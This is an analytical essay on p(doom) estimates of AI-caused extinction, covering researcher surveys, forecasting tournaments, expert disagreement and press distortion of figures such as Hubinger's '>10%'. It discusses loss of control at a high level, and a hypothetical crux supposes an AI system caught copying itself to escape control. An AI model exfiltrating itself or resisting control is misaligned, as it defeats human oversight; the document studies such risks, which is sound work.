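The public learns from a resignation what one researcher fears, but not how many colleagues feel the same. Finding that out requires asking many people the same question, including those who would never raise the subject themselves. AI Impacts, Katja Grace's organisation, did this in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

In the summer of 2022, 738 researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, answered a survey on the future of AI. In October 2023 the same organizers wrote to roughly 20,000 researchers who had published in six venues, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of about 15%. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) described the 2023 survey as, to their knowledge, the largest of AI researchers to that date.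 In October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version that covers both surveys.

In 2023 almost every respondent was asked to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each person also got one of three questions, chosen at random, that were more direct. In the table, "doom" means the survey's phrase "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

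| Probability of what? | 2022 mean / median | 2023 mean / median | Answers in 2023 | Gave 10% or more in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" outcome, assuming machines outdo people at every task | 14% / 5% | 9% / 5% | 2,704 | 38% |
| Future AI advances causing doom | 15.7% / 5% | 16.2% / 5% | 1,321 | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing doom | 20.5% / 10% | 19.4% / 10% | 661 | 51% |
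| Future AI advances causing doom within 100 years | Not asked | 14.4% / 5% | 655 | 41% |

The median probability given for AI ruining humanity through loss of control is twice the median for AI ruining humanity by any route. These answers are inconsistent, because the second outcome includes the first. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. The doubling also exaggerates the difference, because people like round numbers such as 5 and 10. The median is 5% when 47% of them answer 10% or more, and it jumps to 10% when 51% do. But the means differ in the same direction, by more than chance easily explains. Mentioning loss of control probably makes people more worried.

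AI Impacts has not published the 2024 results, which Grace once described as "coming soon". Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024) lets people bet on the next survey's median, and in March 2026 its creator was still extending the deadline to wait for the results. The newest published answers in the series therefore date from seven months after GPT-4's release.

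### One set of answers, three headlines

Imagine that ten researchers answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 71%. Their answers add up to 144, so the mean is 14.4%. The median is the middle of the ordered list, which falls between the two 5s, so it is 5%. Four of the ten give 10% or more. These invented answers match the real results of the 100-year question almost exactly, and a newspaper could truthfully print any of these headlines about them:

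- AI researchers put risk of doom at 14%
- Typical AI researcher sees 5% risk of doom
- Four in ten AI researchers see at least a one-in-ten risk of doom

The person at 71% accounts for nearly half of the mean. If she changed her answer to 21%, the mean would drop to 9.4% and the other two headlines would still be true. The median has the opposite weakness, because it would still be 5% even if the four most worried people all said 100%, which would raise the mean to 41.3%.

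The median better describes a typical researcher. The mean suits a reader who has no idea which of the ten to believe. If you were going to pick one of them at random and adopt their view, your estimate of the chance of doom before picking would be the mean, 14.4%.

Writers seldom explain whether they are using the mean or the median. Grey and Segerie give only the 14.4% mean. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* gives the 5% median but calls it the mean. A median of 5% implies that at least half of the respondents said 5% or more and at least half said 5% or less. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which criticizes the survey, uses the phrase "5 percent or more", although "5% or less" would have supported its argument better.

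### Where "half of AI researchers" comes from

People who argue about AI risk sometimes say that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction. This claim probably comes from the 2022 survey. The companion site to *If Anyone Builds It* reports that 48% of 738 conference attendees gave at least a 10% chance that AI's outcome would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

That wording is close to the original question, but it leaves out the condition that machines outdo people at every task. Only 559 people answered that question, so the 48% is about 270 researchers. Respondents could also count anything they thought was as bad as extinction. In her *FAQ* for AI Impacts, Grace admits that it isn't clear how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that some respondents wrote in about other outcomes.

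When AI Impacts repeated the question in 2023, the share fell from 48% to 38%. Some campaigners still cite the older result, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a treaty to halt the race, uses the newer, less alarming figure and keeps the condition.

The line could also come from the 2023 question about losing control, where 51% of 661 people, or about 340, gave 10% or more. Grace and her colleagues write that these people gave "greater than 10%", but that must be a slip. The median answer was exactly 10%, so no more than half can have been higher, and their chart is labelled "10% or higher".

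In a 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of the AI researchers who answered, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to something about as bad as extinction.

The fall from 48% to 38% is too large to be sampling noise, but it isn't good evidence of growing calm. On the direct question about AI causing doom, the mean rose slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%, and the median did not change.

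### Were the worried more likely to answer?

About 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part. Among those who did, 41% gave an answer of 10% or more on the 100-year question. The share among everyone contacted could range from about 6%, if all the nonrespondents would have answered less than 10%, to about 91%, if all of them would have answered 10% or more. Neither extreme is believable, but the response rate alone can't rule them out.

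Grace offers several reasons to think the bias is small. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts paid people about $50 to take part, which should have attracted some who don't care about the subject. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end of the survey, so few can have quit because of the extinction questions. Most usefully, respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median estimate of 5%.

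This defence works well for the median but less well for the mean. Suppose one respondent in twenty is a safety specialist and these specialists give an average estimate of 50%. Leaving them out would cut the mean on the 100-year question from 14.4% to about 12.5% but hardly change the median.

Self-selection can skew results far more when people choose to attend an event about AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience, asked almost the same question as AI researchers in 2023, gave a mean of 50.5% before the event began, compared with the researchers' 16.2%. In *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, 59 people at a February 2026 summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. A commenter on the survey pointed out that AI ethicists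 are unlikely to attend a "summit on existential security".

A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam, one of the team, writes that the answers differed greatly from the headlines about doom. Grace notes that this survey's response rate was only 4%. The answers needn't conflict with researchers' estimates of extinction risk, because an open question measures which worries come to mind, not how likely people think extinction is. In AI Impacts' own 2023 survey, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

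### Forecasters against experts

Knowing about AI doesn't make researchers good at predicting the future. Those surveyed in 2023 gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. By September 2026, AI had solved one of the most important open problems in mathematics. The researchers' forecasts also depended heavily on wording. They gave machines a 50% chance of beating humans at every task by 2047, but put the same chance for every occupation at 2116, even though an occupation is more or less a set of tasks.

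The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict, therefore brought experts together with superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the exercise. From June to October 2022, 169 people made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, with rewards for being accurate and for arguing persuasively. Grace and colleagues list the medians for AI causing human extinction by 2100:

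| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10.00% |
| General existential-risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14.0% |

The AI experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters', but the two groups' intervals overlap. There were so few AI experts that a different handful could easily have given a much higher or lower median. Individuals disagreed far more than the groups did. According to another commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, the middle 90% of answers across experts and superforecasters ran from about one in a million to 37%.

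The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that months of argument changed few participants' minds, even among the most active and with money on offer for persuading others. Some participants later complained that many of their teammates had barely joined in. The paper also reports that participants who were best at predicting others' views tended to give lower estimates of the risk. Skill at predicting others' views may be a sign of good judgement, but it doesn't require any knowledge of AI.

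By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-range questions had answers. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, which weakens the case for trusting superforecasters simply because of their record. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that language models beat expectations on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and that superforecasters underestimated progress more than experts did.

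The superforecasters, who were the least worried about AI, were also the most wrong about how fast it would improve. That error can explain only part of the gap between their 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%, so it doesn't show that 0.38% is far too low. If a superforecaster had thought there was a 50% chance of AI capable of causing extinction by 2100, learning that such AI was certain to arrive would double the 0.38% to 0.76%. For the same news to raise it to 3%, the superforecaster would have to have started with only a 13% chance of such AI arriving this century.

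### What would change their minds?

The institute followed the tournament with a smaller study in April and May 2023, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. The study brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk, eleven on each side. The concerned side, all experts in the subject, put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical side, nine of them superforecasters, put it at 0.12%, about 170 times lower.

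The two sides worked together to look for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. A participant's possible new estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, must average to her current estimate. Suppose a concerned participant at 20% thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI system will be caught copying itself to escape control by 2030. If seeing that would raise her estimate to 50%, then not seeing it must lower her estimate to about 16.7%, because 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 16.7 ≈ 20. The more likely result would therefore change her estimate only slightly. A sceptic at 0.12% who saw the same event could raise his estimate tenfold and still be at only 1.2%.

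Part of the disagreement was about how hard it is to kill everyone. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a somewhat less extreme outcome, the concerned side's median was 32% and the other side's was 1%. The concerned side's median was then about 30 times higher instead of 170, so some of the original gap came from the definition of doom, and the rest was a real disagreement about the world.

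For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues later interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 more questions whose answers might change people's views. Each conditional tree links an early event to later ones, so a forecaster can say how much each branch would change their estimate. This takes longer than exchanging percentages, but it gives both sides events they can check.

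*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines whether differences in what experts know explain their disagreement. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and got 111 responses, about 10%. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Despite its title, the paper reports no probabilities of doom. Respondents instead rated their agreement with nine statements and their familiarity with various terms from machine learning and AI safety.

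Respondents' answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future AI will have no goals of its own, that "we can always just turn off" a misbehaving system, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. The clusters overlapped. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that the risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

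The least worried respondents also knew the least about AI safety. Of respondents familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of everyone else. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not having read the research.

The evidence for that is weak. Knowing the term "instrumental convergence" (the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation) had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated. Familiarity with the term therefore accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion (−0.23 squared). In the conclusion, Field nevertheless describes the link as strong.

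Safety researchers may also account for much of the link, since they learn these terms at work and may have chosen that work because they were worried. Only about 25 people knew scalable oversight well, and about four of them thought people could always turn AI off. If ten of the 25 were safety researchers who all disagreed, the share among the other 15 would be 27%, much closer to the 41%. The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, which a sceptic could use to argue that worry comes from not understanding engineering.

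Field tested the effect of reading more directly by giving each person one of four short passages at random:

- the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the alignment problem
- the technologist Bill Joy's older warning about new technologies in general
- a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI
- a WIRED article on AI misuse that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction, for comparison

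After the reading, people were slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Field takes this as a sign that their worldviews are robust. The result could equally reflect the limits of the experiment, since only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per passage, and a five-minute excerpt is unlikely to overturn a researcher's view of their own field.

### The forecasts of 2026

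In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about a catastrophe "directly caused by AI" in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median forecasts for two futures. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

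| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Someone who thought the two futures equally likely, and ignored the possibilities between them, would put the risk by 2100 at 6%. None of these figures is a probability of extinction, because nine-tenths of humanity could survive such a catastrophe.

The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public's median was 35%. Superforecasters rated this event likelier than the experts did, so they evidently do not dismiss AI risk in general.

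Even specialists can make mistakes with the wording of such questions. According to a note under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected an earlier report on the same panel after readers spotted an error. The error involved a question that asked people to predict other people's answers.

Some forecasts now come from AI systems. Tim Harford, writing in the Financial Times in September 2026, describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Philip Tetlock, the psychologist best known for studying superforecasters. AI systems in the project estimate the chance of AI-caused disasters of various sizes, starting at a thousand deaths. They put the chance of AI killing about a tenth of humanity below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe of that size from any cause at 8.5% by 2050.

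AI forecasters are good at short-range questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that they beat the public but not the best humans, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* predicted that they would match the best humans within about six months. But nobody has tested them on extinction either. The human surveys are also probably among their sources, so agreement between the AI forecasters and the human panel should not count as independent confirmation.

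### A hunch with a percent sign?

After Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" reached the newspapers, several writers objected that such figures mean nothing. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had argued in 2024 that forecasters have no special knowledge, evidence or models that would make their hunches about AI extinction better than anyone else's. Shendruk (2026) quotes them in *Stop trusting the extinction math*. She points out that rain forecasts draw on physics and centuries of records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash draw on a hundred years of flights. She argues that AI extinction has no comparable basis, so p(doom) is "a hunch with a percent sign". In her view, averaging doesn't help because it only combines many baseless numbers into one.

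Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher and the author of *Prophecy* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion from the spread of the estimates. She compares the superforecasters' 0.38% with the 30.5% that nine other forecasters gave in 2023, and writes that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". The comparison exaggerates the spread somewhat, because the 30.5% was for a catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200 and the 0.38% was for extinction by 2100. According to The Irish Times, she also thinks the superforecasters are "probably closer to an accurate prediction". That is itself a rough estimate of the risk, and it is hard to see how she could make it if everyone were clueless.

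Harford makes a more practical complaint, which is that Tetlock's method of checking forecasts doesn't work for human extinction. The method is to define an event, set a deadline and wait, but after extinction nobody would be left to check. Harford also doubts that an accurate number would be enough. He retells a story about planners at a big mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's total demand for computing power but didn't consider whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. Similarly, someone who knew that p(doom) was exactly 7% would still not know whether to worry about an AI-designed virus or a gradual loss of control.

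The sceptics' strongest evidence comes from an experiment that Grace and colleagues themselves cite. Researchers showed college graduates examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked for the risk of extinction from AI in the form "1 in X". The answers were almost a million times lower than under the usual wording. Answers that depend so much on how the question is asked are unlikely to reflect firm beliefs.

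Grace replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that a person who meant one in a million would round to 0% or 1%, not 5%. She adds that AI researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give numbers similar to or somewhat higher than those of other AI researchers. Her points make it unlikely that all the 5% answers are confused attempts to express a tiny probability, but they don't show that 5% is right.

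Her main defence is that people can't avoid guessing. A government that rushes AI, regulates it or ignores it is acting on some view of the danger, and AI Impacts would rather have thousands of informed guesses in the open than one official's unspoken guess. The surveys also established that some people who work in AI worry about extinction, which others used to deny. Even a very unreliable probability from a researcher is good evidence that the researcher is worried.

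In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who worked on the tournament, compares such forecasts to the surveys of expected inflation that economists have run since the 1960s. Repeating the same questions would show whether opinion was shifting, even if the estimates themselves were wrong. But economists find out each year what inflation was, and extinction forecasts can't be checked that way. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to score people on their forecasts of smaller disasters, which Harford sees as an advantage of the AI-generated forecasts. A forecaster who keeps misjudging the chance that AI will kill a thousand people deserves less trust when estimating the chance that it will kill everyone.

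Defenders can also point out that even the low medians are high for a risk of this size. The superforecasters' 0.38% is about 1 in 260, which makes AI extinction by 2100 over a thousand times as likely as the lightning death in the experiment. In a population of eight billion, that is about 30 million expected deaths. Axios used a 10% risk in its aircraft comparison, but few people would board a plane with even a 0.38% chance of crashing.

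This argument works well against people who cite the superforecasters as a reason to relax, because they have already accepted the number. It works less well against Narayanan and Kapoor, who think 0.38% is as baseless as 10%, because the expected death toll is only as reliable as the probability used to calculate it. At one in a million, near the bottom of the tournament's range, the expected toll falls from 30 million to 8,000.

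How much this matters depends on the decision. A reader commenting on Hanania's newsletter argues that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same policy, which is to try to make the risk far smaller. That is right for cheap precautions. A measure that cut the risk by a tenth would save about 3 million lives in expectation at 0.38% and 40 million at 5%, and would be worth a great deal of money either way. But a permanent ban on advanced AI could also deprive the world of cures and wealth, so the decision to impose one may depend on whether the risk is nearer 0.4% or 15%. Governments cannot yet determine which from any survey or tournament.

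Another of Hanania's readers points out that a low forecast isn't an argument against regulation, because the forecaster may be expecting governments to regulate.

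## Which estimates does the press pick, and what happens to a number on its way to a headline?

Most people will never read a survey of AI researchers. They are more likely to see one person's estimate in a news story, one that a reporter chose over others. Several research teams have measured how the press covers the dangers of AI, but they counted topics and words instead of p(doom) figures, so their results don't show which estimates reporters prefer. They do show that extinction was a small part of the news, at least until late 2024.

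### How much of the news is about extinction?

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, came closest to measuring this. They retrieved the full text of 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024 on news sites in 27 countries. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, summarise every harm that each article attributed to AI. The model found harms in 16,312 of the articles and sorted those harms into categories.

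| Kind of harm | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal, such as breaches of privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as relying too much on AI | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as abusive or violent material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

An article can count towards several rows. The existential row represents about 1,180 articles, or under 3% of the AI articles the researchers retrieved. Even that figure overstates coverage of extinction, because the category includes loss of control that leads to war or cyber conflict. An article with a single sentence about the end of humanity also counts as much as one entirely about it.

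The sorting was rough. Two of the researchers labelled 1,060 harms by hand and agreed almost perfectly, but GPT-4o often disagreed with them, and about 15% of its labels were plainly wrong. The true share could easily be 5% or 9%, but it is very unlikely to be 30%.

Political leaning made a modest difference. Existential risks came up in 9.1% of articles from right-biased outlets and 6.8% of those from left-biased ones, as rated by the website Media Bias/Fact Check. The share was 9.0% in Europe and the Middle East, 6.7% in North America, and lowest in Africa. The figures cover outlets that publish in English, mostly without a paywall, so the European figure leaves out most of what Europeans read.

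The paper's most striking figure, 23.1% for right-biased outlets in Oceania, probably represents three articles. The researchers also report that 61.5% of those outlets' articles covered societal risks, and 3 and 8 articles out of 13 would give these percentages.

The same team's *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) covers 12,385 articles from six countries but has no separate figure for extinction. It puts extinction in a category called "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", which came up in 20.0% of American articles and 21.4% of Israeli ones. Neither number is the share of articles about extinction, because the category also covers complaints that ChatGPT's safeguards break easily.

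The American examples in that paper suggest that "AI safety" means different things to different audiences. Left-biased outlets wrote about weak safeguards, while right-biased ones wrote about AI annihilating humankind or escaping human control. But Allaham and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations and did not count how often each kind appeared. Also, only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles came from right-biased outlets.

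### What changed after ChatGPT?

Worry about losing control of AI was growing in the press long before ChatGPT. In 2017 Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz published a study of thirty years of AI coverage in the New York Times. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) summarises the study as finding that concern about control grew alongside hope for benefits such as better healthcare. Most studies from before ChatGPT, including Fast and Horvitz's, found that the press was positive about AI overall.

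Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared news coverage of AI in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. They gathered 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News and The Times of India, and picked out 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI.

They used frame semantics, a method that treats certain words as signs of a familiar kind of situation with set roles. In the sentence "Scientists warn that AI could wipe us out", the word "warn" signals a warning, "scientists" fills the role of speaker, and the rest is the message. A program labelled every sentence this way, and the researchers counted how often each kind of situation appeared. Unlike a count of gloomy words, this method also records who is giving the warning.

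The share of articles with at least one label related to danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Warnings became about three times as common relative to other labels. Two people also read 200 danger-related sentences from each period. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before ChatGPT and about two-thirds of those from after.

The sheer growth in coverage mattered more than the change in tone. The sites published an average of 132 of these articles a month before ChatGPT and 842 a month afterwards. The number with a danger label therefore rose from about 50 a month to about 377, more than sevenfold. If the tone had stayed exactly the same, the number would still have risen to about 317. (The paper's abstract says that media attention rose tenfold, but its own monthly averages give a little over six.)

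This increase may have had little to do with extinction. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute much of it to practical dangers such as fraud and cheating in exams. The share of danger-related sentences about vague threats also roughly doubled, from about 15% to about 29%, and some of those sentences may have hinted at catastrophe. The sample ends on 31 May 2023, so it includes coverage of the pause letter but only the first day or so of coverage of the one-sentence extinction statement.

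In a much larger 2026 study, Anthis and colleagues analysed 371,312 newspaper articles and 1.39 million tweets from verified accounts, and conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. They identify three main debates: how people should build AI, whether it is a tool or more like a mind, and whether to slow or speed up its development. They don't say what share of the discussion is about extinction, but the third debate helps explain why reporters want p(doom) figures, since readers can quickly see from a number which side the speaker is on.

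These samples all end by October 2024, so they don't cover *AI 2027* or Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Extinction must have made up a much larger share of AI news in September 2026, at least for a few weeks.

### Thirty-nine people with a number

Volunteer editors of an online encyclopedia maintain a table of p(doom) estimates given by named people. In early December 2026 it had 39 entries, 13 of them at 50% or more. The 13 don't include Geoffrey Hinton, who is listed with two estimates.

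The median estimate in the table is 20% if you take the middle of each range and leave out Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, whose entries are "more than zero". AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Only the live streamer Destiny and the technology journalist Casey Newton give exactly that figure in the table.

The numbers in the table are also estimates of different things. Evan Hubinger's is for the next ten years. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gives 50%, assuming someone builds superintelligence. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives a range of 5% to 50%, depending on what counts as doom. These details are in footnotes, which people tend to leave out when they copy a table.

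An estimate can also pick up the wrong date. The table dates Shane Legg's range of 5% to 50% to May 2025, but he gave it in 2011. The later date appears to be when an editor looked up the page. A reader could easily take the estimate for the current opinion of a senior figure at Google DeepMind.

The table includes only people who have given a number somewhere an editor can cite, and people who are very worried have more reason to give one. Nobody designed it as a sample of AI researchers, and it includes a philosopher, a statistician and a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission.

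A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 researchers put the risk at 50% or more, and one in 20 of them says so publicly. Of the other 900, only one in 100 gives a number in public. That makes five high estimates and nine lower ones, so more than a third of the published estimates are at 50% or above, though only a tenth of the researchers hold that view.

Four of the entries come from one programme, Doom Debates, whose host, Liron Shapira, asks every guest for a p(doom) and so puts numbers on record for people who might never have volunteered one. The AI researchers Andrew Critch and David Duvenaud both said 85%, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, said 12%, and Destiny said 5%. The programme has hardly skewed the table upwards, since without these four, 11 of the remaining 35 entries (31%) would be at 50% or more.

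Shapira's episode titles show which numbers he expects to attract viewers. Duvenaud's 85% is in the title of his episode. Destiny's episode title omits his 5% but announces that he raised his p(doom) at the end.

### What makes an estimate newsworthy?

The press is much more likely to pick an estimate from a famous expert. Ryazanov and colleagues cite an earlier study of thirty years of American and British coverage, which found that the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space. They also cite a study of 3,098 articles from four outlets, more than 200 of which were written by one reporter, Cade Metz. The public will hear the same few estimates if a small group of reporters keeps calling the same experts.

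In the months after ChatGPT's release, the press also relied more on quoted statements and on people in positions of power, such as chief executives. That favors Altman's opinion over that of an unknown researcher who has thought about the question for longer.

Extreme estimates make better stories than moderate ones. Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9% can be enough for a headline by itself, but a professor's estimate of 4% is not much of a story. A very low number can work too, especially with a vivid comparison. Yann LeCun has said that AI is less likely to wipe us out than an asteroid. The software engineer Grady Booch compared the risk to the chance that all the oxygen in his room moves to one corner and suffocates him.

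A broadcaster who wants an argument will look for a guest from each end of the range. Among the ten imaginary researchers from the discussion of surveys, who answered 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 71%, the broadcaster would choose the one who said 71% and one of the two who said 0%. Viewers would see a field evenly split between doom and no risk, though seven of the ten gave answers in between.

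Lists of estimates tend to leave out people who don't give a number. The encyclopedia's table omits Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who wrote that he didn't know his probability of extinction, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think such numbers are baseless. Hassabis called the risk "worth researching really carefully", which the table lists as "more than zero". Almost anyone would agree that the risk is above zero, so the figure conveys less than his words did.

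Even critics of p(doom) choose whose estimates to show. Shendruk, who called it "a hunch with a percent sign", illustrated her article with a table of estimates from five people: Altman, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk, Dan Hendrycks and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Two of the five estimates are above 80%. The table leaves out LeCun and other well-known sceptics, though including them would have supported her point that estimates vary widely.

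An unknown person can still make news if there is an event to report, as Coxon did by resigning. He gave no percentage, but Hubinger gave one in reply, and reporters soon began to change it.

### What happened to "more than 10%"

In his reply to Coxon, Hubinger wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". In the next sentence he gave his own estimate of the chance, ">10%" within a decade.

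Several outlets handled this well. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quoted both sentences in full. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* also included his follow-up about the low risk from current models. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* explained that Anthropic had not officially put a 10% probability on extinction.

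Others altered the estimate in small ways. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, dropped the "more than" from the headline. A person who says "more than 10%" might think 12% or 40%, so a flat 10% presents the bottom of a range as a best guess. The summary of the same article for the San Francisco site SFist says that the danger exists "without proper safeguards", a condition Hubinger had not attached to his number.

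The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) wrongly attributes the estimate to Anthropic in a box of key facts above the article, though the article itself correctly attributes it to Hubinger. The mistake is easy to understand, since he wrote "we" in one sentence and "I" in the next. But it presents one employee's opinion as the company's assessment of its own product, which would be a far bigger story.

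The worst error reversed the meaning. In a CNN report, *‘Gambling with our lives’*, Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman (2026) wrote that Hubinger believed the chance was "under 10% over the next decade". Most likely, someone misread the ">" sign in Hubinger's estimate. "Under 10%" could mean one in a million, and it excludes every probability that Hubinger meant.

CNN supplies stories to other outlets, so the mistake spread. Scripps News and KEYT, a California station, carried the report with "under 10%" in it. Later, updated copies at the Utah site KSL and at Egypt Independent include a new statement from Anthropic but still contain the error. KSL's copy links to Hubinger's post, where readers could quickly have spotted the mistake.

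Four outlets that print the same wrong figure are repeating one mistake, so they don't confirm each other. Repetition doesn't add evidence for a correct figure either, because a p(doom) estimate that appears in twenty newspapers is still one person's estimate.

Some changes to numbers are harmless. In stories about Coxon, The Korea Times reported that more than 1,000 AI employees had signed July's letter on pacing AI, CBS reported more than 1,300, and CNN reported nearly 1,400. All three figures are consistent with a total in the 1,300s.

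### From ten years to four

Hubinger's deadline also got shorter. His estimate covered the decade to about September 2036, but The Irish Times wrote of a more than 10% chance that everyone would be dead by the next World Cup, in 2030. It also credited the forecast to a "whistleblower" at Anthropic, which sounds more like Coxon, who had quit, than Hubinger, who still worked there. Shendruk quoted Hubinger's post correctly but a few paragraphs later described the same estimate as a chance that AI destroys us "by 2030".

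The 2030 date probably came from Coxon, who had written that people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". The two men's phrases sound alike, and reports usually put them close together. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) opened by saying that three researchers had warned AI could destroy humans "this decade", which merged their different timescales.

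The change makes the estimate much more alarming. If the risk is exactly 10% over ten years and the same each year, it is about 4% over the first four years, since 1 − 0.9^0.4 ≈ 0.041. A steady risk that reached 10% in four years would reach about 23% in ten. The real risk may not be steady, because Hubinger considers today's models fairly safe and worries about a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet. How much of his 10% falls before 2030 depends on when he expects superintelligence, and he didn't give a date.

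Hubinger wrote that AI could kill everyone and then gave a probability, presumably that it will. Many reports merged the two into "a more than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans", which is a weaker claim if read literally. There is a 100% chance that a coin could land heads, but only a 50% chance that it will. Financial Express put a merged sentence like this in quotation marks, though it quoted his actual words straight afterwards.

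### A 50% chance of what?

Headlines can mislead even when they get the number right. In May 2023 The Independent ran the headline *ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'*. The "creator" was Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI but left before the company released ChatGPT.

The 50% is close to the broadest estimate on the list Christiano had published the week before, a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future. Most readers of a headline about doom probably picture everyone dying, and his estimate for that must have been below 20%.

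The Independent could reasonably use the word "doom", since Christiano had called his own list "My views on 'doom'". The encyclopedia's table also gives his p(doom) as 50% and cites the newspaper article. His more detailed estimates are in a footnote.

### Five questions to ask about an estimate

Whoever quotes a p(doom) figure should be able to answer five questions about it. The table applies them to three of the numbers above.

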